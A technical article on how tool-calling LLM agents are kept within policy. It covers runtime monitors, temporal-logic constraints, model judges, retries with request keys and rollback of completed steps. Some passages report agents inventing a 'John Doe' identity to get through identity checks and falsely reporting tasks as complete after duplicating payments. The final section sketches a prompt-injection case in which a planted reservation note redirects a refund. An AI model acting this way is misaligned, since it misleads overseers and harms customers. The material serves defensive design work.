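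### A cancellation attempted too early

In this run, which extends an example by He and colleagues, the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it:

| Proposed call | What the monitor finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `get_reservation(RES123)` | no safety rule limits lookups | runs and returns the record |
| `cancel_reservation(RES123)` | no flown check for R1, no age calculation for R2 | blocked |
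| `check_no_flown(RES123)` | no safety rule limits it | runs and returns true |
| `hours_difference(booked_at, NOW)` | no safety rule limits it | runs and returns 12 |
| `cancel_reservation(RES123)` | R1 and R2 hold | runs, and the status is "cancelled" |
| `get_reservation(RES123)` | no safety rule limits lookups | runs and shows "cancelled" |
| `refund(RES123, 240)` | R3 holds | runs |
| none, the agent finishes | R4 holds | the run ends |

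The two cancellation attempts are identical and only the earlier entries in the trace differ, so a filter that checked each call on its own would have to allow both or block both.

When the monitor blocks the first attempt, it sends the model the rule that the call would break and the name of the missing call. Here the model uses this feedback to recover, but recovery is not always so simple.

### Strict and guided execution

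Without a plan, the monitor could still produce the run above. He and colleagues offer two ways to use the plan as well.

In guided mode, the usual setting, the model gets the plan as a flowchart that loses branches as tool results rule them out. If `hours_difference` returns 26, the cancelling branch disappears and only the refusal branch remains. The model can still try to call any tool, and the monitor blocks only calls that break a contract or a constraint.

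In strict mode, only the plan's next enabled step may run. If the agent tries to cancel while the plan is at `flown_check`, the software blocks the call without checking R1, because the plan has no cancellation at that point. The separate monitor is off in this mode, so SOTERIA accepts only fully verified plans.

Strict mode can block harmless calls. Suppose a customer says, "Cancel RES123, and also look up RES456," but the plan covers only the cancellation. The agent calls `get_reservation(RES456)` just before cancelling. Guided mode allows the lookup, which changes nothing and breaks no rule, and the customer gets an answer. Strict mode blocks it because the plan has only a cancellation at that point, so the agent would need a new plan to look up the reservation.

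Guided mode has the opposite weakness, since it allows any action the constraints don't forbid. If the airline has a tool for issuing travel vouchers and no rule about vouchers, a guided agent can give the customer a $500 voucher. A strict agent can do so only if the plan includes that step. Strict mode therefore makes sense where the constraints may have gaps and the procedure rarely varies, while guided mode suits conversations where customers add requests as they go.

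A strict system should compare arguments as well as tool names. He and colleagues describe strict mode as rejecting calls to tools that aren't available at the current state. If the system matched only tool names, an agent could check RES123 and then cancel RES456 at the plan's cancellation step.

### Agent-C's rule language

SOTERIA's monitor checks a call only once it is finished, whereas Agent-C applies constraints while the model is still generating the call. Agent-C also needs no plan. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (December 2025) and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

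Its rule language has five main predicates, where P and Q are tools and a and b are conditions:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Before(P, a, Q, b)` | whenever the agent calls P and a is true, it has already made a call to Q for which b is true |
| `After(P, a, Q, b)` | whenever the agent calls P and a is true, it later makes a call to Q for which b is true |
| `Forall(P, a)` | a is true for every call to P |
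| `Exists(P, a)` | a is true for at least one call to P |
| `Seq(P, a, Q, b)` | the agent calls P and later Q, with both conditions true |

R1 and R4 could be written like this:

```
Before(cancel_reservation(rid = r1), True,
       k: check_no_flown(rid = r2),
       r1 == r2 && output(k) == true)

After(cancel_reservation(rid = r1), True,
      get_reservation(rid = r2),
      r1 == r2)
```

`output(k)` is the result of an earlier call. `After` can't refer to results, because they don't exist yet when the software tests the rule. Agent-C can therefore require a read-back but can't require it to show "cancelled".

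A rule can also query the tools' own data through `state(...)`, using read-only functions that the tool developers supply. One test shows why this is useful. A customer returning an order demands the refund on a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, which the shop's policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its prompt and still tried to make the refund. Agent-C blocked it with this condition:

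```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The original payment method might not appear in the trace, so the software looks it up in the database. The condition is slightly too weak on its own, because it accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, while the policy allows only a gift card already in the customer's account.

### Asking whether the trace can still be saved

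Agent-C turns the rules Ψ and the trace τ, including the proposed call, into logical formulas. It then asks the solver Z3 whether both can be true together:

accept the call if ⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable

The trace formula fixes only the calls so far, so Z3 is free to invent the rest of the run. The question is whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. This is very close to Alpern and Schneider's test for safety violations, and it treats R1 and R4 differently without needing separate code for each:

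| Trace with the proposed event | Can a continuation satisfy R1 and R4? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| look up, cancel | no, the flown check can't come earlier now | reject |
| look up, check (true), cancel | yes, if a lookup follows | accept |
| look up, check (true), cancel, end | no, the run has no more calls | refuse a normal ending |

In the last case, Agent-C ends the run with an error status instead of sending the model's closing message. The error doesn't undo the cancellation or supply the missing read-back. Kamath and colleagues therefore prove compliance for runs that end normally.

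A logically valid continuation of the plan may still be impossible to carry out. For example, the Z3 check will pass a cancellation because a lookup could follow it, even if the lookup service is down.

### Backtracking and reprompting

What happens to a rejected call depends on how much access the software has to the model. With an open-weight model, which developers can run themselves, Agent-C can erase part of what the model has just written:

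1. The model writes the tool's name.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, the software erases that argument and the model tries again.
3. When all the required arguments are there, the software runs the `state` queries and calls Z3.
4. If Z3 doesn't confirm that a compliant continuation exists, the software erases the whole call and the model starts again from the tool's name.

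This method needs the probability of every possible next token, which companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal. For those models, Agent-C checks the complete reply and sends the entire prompt again if the reply fails. If either method reaches its limit on attempts, the software adds an error message to the model's history and moves on to the next turn.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B. The token counts are averages per call from the software to the agent. The safe success rate is the share of tasks completed correctly without breaking any rules.

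| | Retail, backtracking | Retail, reprompting | Airline, backtracking | Airline, reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success rate | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Rejected output tokens | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

Both methods kept every rule in every task, so the benefit of backtracking is in cost and, to a lesser extent, completed tasks.

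### Agent-C's results

The main tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. With Agent-C, conformance (the share of tasks with no rule broken) was 100% for every model.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
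| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Agent-C helped the weaker model far more than the two closed models. Across both sets of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 gained only 3.2 percentage points and GPT-5 only 3.3, according to the conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*.

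The researchers also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline scenarios in which a user tries to get the agent to break the policy. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful task in 29.4% of the retail runs and 11.8% of the airline runs. With Agent-C, no model did so in any run.

One would expect perfect conformance from software that accepts only calls its formulas allow, whether or not those formulas match the written policy. The checking also slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without any guard.

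### When the facts change between check and use

Everything so far assumes that an answer from `check_no_flown` stays true. Suppose the customer's first flight leaves at 14:00:

| Time | Event | Tracked state | Environment state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:55 | `check_no_flown(RES123)` returns true | unflown | unflown |
| 13:56 | the agent asks the customer to confirm | unflown | unflown |
| 14:00 | the flight departs with the customer on board | unflown | flown |
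| 14:02 | the customer taps "yes" and the agent cancels | unflown | flown |

R1 requires an earlier check that returned true, and the trace contains one, so the monitor allows the cancellation. The customer gets 240 dollars back for a flight they have already boarded. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

R2 can fail in the same way. The plan sets `NOW` when it starts, so a booking that was 23 hours and 55 minutes old at that point still counts as recent ten minutes later.

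Agent-C's `state` queries read current data instead of relying on the trace, but Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data during the run. That assumption is reasonable for a benchmark with one simulated customer, but an airline's database changes all day.

**Rereading just before the write** is the easiest defence. The agent should ask for confirmation first, then run the two checks, then cancel. A constraint can enforce this by allowing no conversation between the check and the cancellation:

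```
∀ c: cancel_reservation. ∃ k: check_no_flown.
  k ≺ c ∧ k.rid = c.rid ∧ k.result = true
  ∧ ¬∃ a: ask_customer. k ≺ a ∧ a ≺ c
```

Checking state at each step shortens the gap between the check and the action from minutes to the time the model takes to write the next call. Software can shorten it further by repeating the check immediately before sending the cancellation, but can't eliminate it. Agent-C, for instance, reads the state and then calls Z3, which may take up to two minutes before it times out.

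**A version-conditional write** lets the booking system detect a change. Each record has a version number that goes up with every edit, and the agent sends back the number it saw:

```
cancel_reservation(rid="RES123", if_version=7)
```

If the record is now at version 8, the system rejects the update and the agent has to read the record again. Many web services already work this way. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, for example, lists an error for updates with an outdated version label (etag) and advises fetching the latest version first.

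The version check detects only changes to the RES123 record itself. If departures are stored in a separate flight table, the flight can leave without changing the version of RES123, and the cancellation will go through. The check also can't detect that the 24-hour limit has passed, because that doesn't change any record. It can also block a legitimate cancellation, since a new seat assignment would raise the version and the agent would have to reread the record before cancelling.

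**Enforcement inside the booking service** makes the test part of the write:

```
UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE rid = 'RES123' AND status = 'active'
  AND flights_flown = 0
  AND booked_at >= NOW() - INTERVAL '24 hours';
```

If any condition is false at that moment, the statement changes nothing and the tool can return a refusal. When the flight data is in another table, the database must also prevent that table from changing until the update finishes.

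| Method | Flight departs after the check | Booking passes 24 hours | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread before writing | caught, except in the last short gap | caught, except in the last short gap | only a change to the agent |
| Version-conditional write | caught if a departure changes the version | missed | a tool that accepts a version |
| Enforcement in the service | caught | caught | control over the booking system |

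Enforcement in the service is the strongest method, but a company whose agent uses someone else's tools may have to rely on rereading. The service can check only what is in its database, so if a departure is entered ten minutes late, all three methods will miss it until then.

### A model as the judge of each call

Some companies use a second model instead of formulas to check each call. Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, are a recent example. An administrator writes rules in ordinary English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above 75 dollars. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the check then works like this:

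1. The agent's model proposes a tool call.
2. A gateway between the agent and the model intercepts the reply.
3. A judge model receives the proposed call, the user's request, the conversation history, the list of tools and the rules.
4. It decides whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules.
5. If the call fails either test, the agent receives a denial message in its place.

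The software does not translate the rules into a formal language, so the judge can apply a clause that can't be written as a formula. Administrators can turn off the test of the user's intent. They can also find badly worded rules before enforcing them by using a dry-run mode, which records verdicts without blocking anything. The software logs each verdict with a reason.

The intent test covers a serious gap in the monitor. Like the plan verifier, the monitor doesn't receive the customer's message, so it would allow the correct procedure to run on RES456 when the customer asked about RES123. A judge that has read the message has a good chance of noticing the wrong number.

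But a judge can give different verdicts on the same call. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Google engineer, Deepti Sehrawat, who warns of this and recommends using the policies alongside other controls. Sehrawat adds that the judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so developers must supply any other fact a rule depends on. The judge would therefore also miss the 14:00 departure, because the conversation contains only the earlier result of `check_no_flown`.

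The judge also examines only calls that the agent proposes, so if the agent stops after cancelling, R4 stays broken. Another gap is that Google Cloud doesn't support streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece.

Tests of other model judges give mixed results. He and colleagues used NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit, to have each agent's own model review every call against the full policy. The figures show conformance without and with the judge:

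| Model | Airline | Retail | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.0% → 76.0% | 86.0% → 87.7% | 41.9% → 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0% → 62.0% | 90.4% → 90.4% | 51.2% → 62.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% → 60.0% | 88.6% → 91.2% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% → 82.0% | 87.7% → 86.8% | 55.8% → 69.8% |

The judge helped noticeably on the office tasks but hardly at all on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, it did not change the conformance of Opus 4.6, the strongest model.

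A judge can also block too much. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to apply written policies. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, DynaGuard raised conformance from 37.7% to 77.1% but cut the safe success rate from 25.5% to 9.6%. It also missed some obvious violations, such as the agent opening a customer's order without first confirming who the customer was, which a single `Before` rule would have prevented. Neither test included Google's judge, which may well be better than the two that were tested.

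The two kinds of check fail in different places:

| Situation | Monitor with R1 to R4 | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation without a flown check | always blocks it | may overlook the missing call |
| Correct procedure on the wrong reservation | allows it | will probably notice |
| Unreasonable compensation, with no fixed limit | has no rule to apply | can form a view, which may vary |
| Agent stops before the read-back | reports it at the end | has no call to judge |
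| Flight departs after the check | allows the cancellation | allows the cancellation |

The monitor should therefore check amounts, order and identifiers, even though the judge can read rules about them. Google's own example of a 75-dollar refund limit needs only a comparison between two numbers, which a program will always get right. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) also describe fixed rules for agent traffic, with conditions on tool names, read-only status and web addresses. Those conditions concern only the current request, so a rule like R1 still needs a monitor that keeps the trace.

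Software should run the monitor first and send the judge only the calls that pass. The monitor uses no tokens, while in a sample log entry from Google Cloud, the judge used 1,859 to approve one refund. As with plan review, the judge's approval shouldn't override a block.

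## Recovering when a step fails or is blocked

When a monitor blocks a call, the customer still has no refund, and the agent must find a permitted way forward or explain why there isn't one. Calls can also go wrong after the monitor has allowed them. The model may see little difference, since each event just adds an error to its history, but four events need different responses:

| Event | Example | What has changed | First response |
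|---|---|---|---|
| The call failed with no effect | the refund service rejects a call with a missing field | nothing | correct the call or try again |
| The effect is unknown | the refund call times out | perhaps the customer's balance | find out, or repeat the call in a way that can't pay twice |
| The call ran but broke its postcondition | the cancellation call returns a record that is still "active" | unclear, because the tool doesn't match its contract | stop the plan and reread the record |
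| The monitor blocked the call | cancellation without a flown check | nothing, because the tool never ran | take a permitted step |

A server error can arrive before or after the service makes a change, so the error message doesn't always show whether the change happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested both cases with identical messages. When the change had gone through, six frontier models still repeated it in 8% of runs. Software should therefore assume that nothing changed only after errors that the service documents as having no effect, such as a refusal because of overload.

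The timing of a failure also determines which remedy works. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, interrupted tool calls at three points in four multi-step workflows. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered, counting only tasks they could complete when nothing went wrong:

| Method | Failure before the change | Failure halfway through | Change complete, reply lost |
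|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77.2% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with a request key | 77.4% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Retry with a local log of calls | 76.7% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Request keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, barely helped because none of these four services supported them. Failures partway through a step were the hardest to recover from. In one workflow, Git had left a lock file behind, so every further attempt failed. Checking before retrying worked only for a cloud deployment, where a lookup showed that the new service already existed and the agent only had to redirect traffic to it. The researchers added this check-then-retry method after the main study, so its results are exploratory.

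### A decision procedure

For the airline's agent, the responses fit together like this:

1. **If the monitor blocked the call**, take the next permitted step in the plan. If there is none, replan the remainder or refuse the request.
2. **If the call had no effect**, correct a faulty argument, or retry a temporary fault after a pause, up to a fixed limit. If that fails, replan the remainder.
3. **If the effect is unknown**, repeat the call only with the request key from the first attempt. If the tool doesn't accept keys, reread the record. Retry only if the answer proves that the first request has ended without an effect and can't take effect later. Otherwise, ask a person.
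4. **If the postcondition failed**, stop the plan, mark the affected records as unknown and reread them. A person should decide whether the tool or its contract is wrong.
5. **If the goal is now out of reach**, undo the completed steps if leaving them in place would be worse for the customer. Then stop and report what has and hasn't happened.

Models tend not to report honestly in the last step. In Li's tests, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. The software should therefore build the report from the trace and list every call whose effect is still unknown.

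### The refund that times out

Suppose the agent has cancelled RES123 and calls `refund(RES123, 240)`, but the call times out. The agent looks for a refund in the airline's records and finds none. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out that three situations would look like this: the request ended without doing anything, it is still in progress, or it has succeeded but the lookup is out of date. For the refund, the final payments would be:

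| Agent's next action | Request had no effect | Request still in progress | Refund paid, lookup out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with the same key | 240 dollars | 240 dollars | 240 dollars |
| Repeat with a new key or none | 240 dollars | 480 dollars | 480 dollars |
| Leave it unresolved | 0 dollars | 240 dollars | 240 dollars |

A blind retry causes a duplicate payment in two of the three situations. Repeating the call with the same key is the only option that gives the right result in all three.

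Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if the service guarantees that the repeated request will have no second effect, or if the evidence establishes that the first request has not taken effect and cannot do so later. Under this rule, a retry can be unjustified even if it happens to pay the customer exactly once.

A status check can meet the second condition if it reads the payment system's own record of the request. "Failed, will not run" justifies a retry, "in progress" means the agent should wait, and "paid" means it should continue without paying again. An empty list of refunds doesn't distinguish between these cases.

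Verified plans don't remove the problem. The strict mode of SOTERIA, a system by He and colleagues, returns an execution error such as a network timeout to the model, which tries again from the same state. This is reasonable for `get_reservation` but risky for `refund`. The stronger refund precondition, which compares the amount with what remains to be refunded, would block a second payment only if the software's tracked state counted the 240 dollars as possibly paid.

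### When checking first is not enough

Li measured how often agents make this mistake in Limbo, a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. The study covered 25,930 runs with nine models and injected faults such as lost replies and delayed requests. When an action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, checking didn't prevent duplicates, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%, because the agent received no error and so had no reason to check.

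Li also proves that checking can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose the refund tool doesn't accept a key, and the agent always gets the refund paid within ten minutes if the first request is lost. To do this, it must send a second request within that time. Now suppose the first request is only delayed and goes through after twelve minutes. Until then, every lookup returns the same answer as if the request were lost, so the agent still sends a second request, and the customer gets 480 dollars.

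The agent can avoid this if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before checking. When every delayed request in the simulation took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes achieved the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour achieved the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every tool supported request keys and the software attached them, 94% of runs succeeded in an average of 1.5 minutes.

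An unreliable lookup can lead to more duplicate actions than having no lookup. Agents duplicated 28% to 31% of the repeatable actions that they could look up, but only 13% of those that they could not. Without a lookup, frontier models asked a human operator in 87% of cases. A safety feature also increased duplicates for GPT-6 Sol. When the model received a message that the software would verify any retry, it asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

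### Request keys

A request key, or idempotency key, identifies one intended action. The service stores the key with the outcome of the first request. If the key arrives again, the service returns that outcome instead of repeating the action:

```
refund("RES123", 240, key="plan-81/step-6")  →  no reply
refund("RES123", 240, key="plan-81/step-6")  →  receipt for one

240-dollar refund
```

The first attempt must include the key, and every retry must reuse it. In Li's tests, 432 retries of delayed requests reused the original key, and none created a duplicate. Of 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% created duplicates. In two more cases, the model generated a new key for the retry, and both created duplicates. Even with the original key, a retry may be unsafe after the period for which the service stores the key.

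Keys have to identify the action correctly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes a key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time period. If software recalculated that key after the period ended, a retry would count as a new request. The keys in UndoBench leave out the time, so two genuine 50-dollar payments to the same customer within one task would count as one. With a structured plan, a simple solution is to make the key from the plan's number and the step's number. Retries of step 6 then share a key, while a separate payment in another step gets its own.

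The agent's software should attach the key without involving the model. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes with either label.

Perhaps few tools support keys at present, but the benefit is large when they do. In UndoBench, only three of 12 test workflows used services that recognised repeated keys. When Sah and colleagues extended that support to all 12, the recovery rate after a lost reply rose from 33.2% to 97.2%. In Limbo, adding keys to every tool cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, because agents used them when available.

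### Undoing completed steps

Sometimes the agent can't finish the task but has already changed something. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't find a car. A database could hold all three changes and commit them together or not at all, but the flight and hotel companies won't keep their records locked while the agent looks for a car.

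In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long transactions of this kind. A saga divides the work into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating step. If a later step fails, software runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

```
book flight  →  book hotel  →  book car fails
cancel flight  ←  cancel hotel  ←
```

Completed steps have to be undone in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Each compensating step needs data from the original call, such as the hotel's confirmation number, so the software has to log that data.

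A compensating step doesn't return everything to how it was; cancelling the hotel, for example, may incur a fee. *UndoBench* therefore classifies effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. In the airline example, an agent can reverse a change to a draft record. It can compensate for a cancellation by rebooking the flight if a seat is still available, though the fare may be higher. To compensate for a refund, it would have to charge the customer again, which may require their consent. Sending a confirmation email is irreversible.

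Steps that the agent can't undo therefore belong as late in the plan as the rules allow. If the agent emails the customer that the refund is complete and the payment then fails, the agent can only send an apology. The agent should also check that the refund service is available before it cancels RES123. The refund could still fail after that check, because the cancellation must come first.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds this delay into the agent's software. It makes reversible changes in a temporary copy and holds outward-facing actions, such as emails, in an outbox until the task is ready to commit. The outbox suits a confirmation email but is less useful for a booking whose confirmation number a later step needs, because that number doesn't exist until the outbox sends the booking.

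### Rollback systems for LLM agents

*SagaLLM* (2025), one of several adaptations of sagas to LLM agents, stores the inputs, outputs and reasoning behind each operation, and uses a dependency graph to coordinate compensation across a workflow. Perera and colleagues object that *SagaLLM* relies on a model to find the compensating operations and their inputs, and that unexpected errors can trigger repeated, expensive replanning.

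Their own system, RAC, records every tool call in a log and responds to an error in a fixed order:

1. If the error seems temporary, it retries the call after a pause.
2. If that fails, it asks a model for an alternative tool.
3. If that fails too, it compensates for the completed calls in reverse order.
4. It adds a summary to the agent's history so that the model can decide what to do next.

RAC looks for the compensating tool first in the tool's MCP definition, then in the developer's settings, and asks a model only if neither specifies one. On complex problems from τ²-bench and REALM-Bench, a set of planning and scheduling tasks, it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than LLM-based recovery methods in both speed and token use. Those figures don't measure how often the rollback left every record correct.

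The fixed order is risky for the airline's refund. If RAC classifies the timeout as temporary, it will retry and may pay twice, unless the tool accepts an idempotency key. If it can't find a compensating tool, it treats the original call as having had no side effects. This assumption is false for an email tool, and Perera and colleagues acknowledge that it is a simplification.

A local log also isn't enough to show what happened on another company's server. In *UndoBench*, a method that logged its own calls but couldn't query the service did little better than plain retry after a lost reply. Across the 12 test workflows, it recovered 21.9% of runs with the two commercial models, compared with 21.5% for plain retry.

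Other systems restore an earlier state directly. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's history and its environment to a checkpoint, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the model a rollback tool whose only input is a reason. The tool returns the agent to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. Restoring both history and environment works well for files in a sandbox, a closed test environment. But restoring the agent's history after a refund doesn't bring the money back, and an agent with no record of the payment might make it again. According to Li, AgentRewind avoids repeating such payments by treating external calls as irreversible and replaying their results from a log.

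### The Verifier Tax study

Undoing and retrying deal with calls that ran. What happens after a block is a separate question, and the best-known study of it gives a discouraging answer. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They tested three kinds of agent, three times on each task, for a total of 2,970 episodes:

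- **Tool-Calling** has no verifier and runs every proposed call.
- **Triad** uses the same model as planner, actor and verifier. The planner describes the next step in prose, the actor proposes a call, and the verifier approves or rejects it.
- **Triad-Safety** also gives the verifier the policy rules.

After a rejection, the actor receives the reason and tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the software accepts the last proposal anyway. An episode counts as a safe success if the final database is correct and the agent broke no rule about checking identity, getting confirmation or using real identifiers.

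| Model and tasks | Success, Tool-Calling | Safe success, Tool-Calling | Safe success, Triad | Safe success, Triad-Safety | Tokens, Triad-Safety against Tool-Calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

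Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings, and the agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The researchers call this extra token use the verifier tax. Dantas and colleagues regard the gap between blocked actions and safe tasks as the most consequential single-study finding in their survey. They attribute the gap to agents inventing identifiers to get around blocked paths.

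The table doesn't support that explanation, because safe success was just as low without a verifier, when the agent had no blocked paths to get around. The researchers' main example of an invented identifier also comes from the Tool-Calling agent. A customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to give personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool returned an account, and the benchmark recorded a success.

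### What the 94% measures

The paper's most quoted figure is that verifiers stopped up to 94.1% of violations. This is a share of non-compliant proposals, as the results section defines it, but the abstract describes it as a share of actions, and the introduction and conclusion describe it as a share of episodes. It can't be a share of episodes, because it comes from GPT-OSS-20B's retail tasks, where each agent with a verifier ran 345 episodes. Verifiers intervened 188 times for Triad and 157 times for Triad-Safety, so at most 54% of episodes can have had an intervention.

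Even so, the 94.1% figure can't cover every kind of violation. Invented identifiers appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. If the verifier had missed one in each of those episodes and still stopped 94.1% of all violations, it would have needed about 5,000 rejections, roughly twice as many as the whole study recorded. A likely reason is that the verifier's instructions required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. An agent can enter a made-up name in these searches, so the instructions allowed the most common violation through.

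The abstract contrasts GPT-OSS-20B's recovery rate of 21% on simpler tasks with almost 0% on retail tasks, but these numbers seem to come from different columns of the results. After policy rejections under Triad-Safety, the model completed 20.9% of airline tasks and 17.4% of retail tasks. The near-zero retail figure is for safety rejections and, for this model, is based on three cases. The study defines recovery as completing the task after a block, whether or not the agent followed every rule.

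A single rejection did little damage. Agents with verifiers completed 21.3% of episodes with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% of those with only rejections and 7.7% of those with both. Automatic acceptance after three rejections is a poor design for a safety system, but it had little effect on these results because it happened in only 28 episodes. When Sah and colleagues counted those episodes as failures, the number of successes fell by only one.

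The study therefore shows that an LLM verifier with a serious gap in its instructions couldn't make two weak agents safe, and that it used a lot of tokens. It doesn't show that blocking makes agents fail. In the tests of Agent-C described earlier, blocking by formal rules raised the safe success rate. No independent study has replicated the main figures, and Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest rating for certainty.

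The researchers propose "strict grounding gates", which would reject any identifier that doesn't appear in earlier tool results. This is similar to the source column in the RES123 plan. The gate would also have to accept values from the customer's messages, since the customer supplied `RES123`. "John Doe" came from neither source, so ordinary software could have stopped that search.

### A permitted route after a block

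When a step is rejected, the agent needs to know what it can do instead. In one successful recovery from *The Verifier Tax*, a customer asked for a full refund on a flight they said they had booked ten hours earlier, but the record showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old. The agent started to process the refund anyway, and the verifier blocked it. The agent then had to work out for itself what to do next. It explained the policy, kept to the recorded date when the customer objected, and passed the case to a human.

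He and colleagues argue that a verified plan can supply the route in advance. In SOTERIA's guided mode, the route is on the flowchart of remaining steps, which they call a worklist. After the lookup of RES123, it would look roughly like this:

```
next:  check_no_flown(RES123)
then:  hours_difference(booked_at, NOW)
then:  if unflown and hours <= 24:
           cancel_reservation(RES123), read it back, finish
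       else:
           refuse and explain
```

If the model tries to cancel now, the monitor blocks the call. The blocked call changes nothing, so the worklist stays the same, and its first line is the missing check. The model doesn't have to invent a route, and if the plan is fully verified, every route on the list has already passed the verifier.

The remaining steps of a partly verified plan may break a rule, and if no suitable branch exists, the model falls back on its own reasoning. The experiments don't isolate the worklist's effect, because He et al. added components one at a time but never tested their monitor without a plan. Still, adding the monitor to agents with plans didn't lower the share of tasks completed, which suggests that an agent can still finish its task after a step is blocked.

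A plan can include a route for the refund timeout too, if the tool reports an unknown outcome as a normal result:

```
    @state
    def after_refund():
        if payment.status == "paid":
            goto(finished)
        elif payment.status == "unknown":
            goto(check_payment)
        else:
            goto(ask_staff)
```

A small wrapper around `refund` would turn a timeout into the status "unknown", which the tool's contract would list as a possible result. The verifier would then reject any plan with no branch for that status, because the agent could get stuck after receiving it. Without the wrapper, the contract describes only calls that finish, so a plan that doesn't handle timeouts can pass every check.

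If the plan has no suitable route, the agent needs a new plan for the rest of the task, and it must start from the current state. For example, if RES123 is already cancelled and only the refund has failed, a new "cancel and refund" plan would fail at once because the reservation is no longer active.

The check on the new plan should also account for earlier calls. As He and colleagues describe it, SOTERIA's verifier starts each plan with empty call logs. Suppose the agent has cancelled RES123 but not yet read it back. The verifier could approve a new plan without the read-back, since that plan contains no cancellation. The monitor keeps the full trace and would report the violation of R4 when the task ends, but starting the verifier's logs with the calls already made would be better.

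Dantas and colleagues list verified replanning after a violation as an open problem. Among the studies they reviewed, Agent-C came closest. It has the model replace a single forbidden call with a permitted one. SOTERIA writes and checks a new plan at each conversation turn, but when the monitor blocks a call within a turn, the agent still depends on the old plan or its own judgment.

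## Keeping untrusted content from changing the plan

Tools return text, and a model may obey an instruction in that text as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Suppose each reservation has a free-text notes field that travel agencies can edit, and that `refund` takes a third argument, the account to pay. Someone with an agency login adds a note to RES123 with an instruction to send any refund to another account. When the agent looks up the reservation, the note enters the model's history along with the customer's request. If the model follows the note, the 240 dollars go to that account instead of the customer's.

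R1 to R4 allow this payment. R3 requires the amount to come from the record, which it does, and no rule mentions the account.

### What a fixed plan prevents

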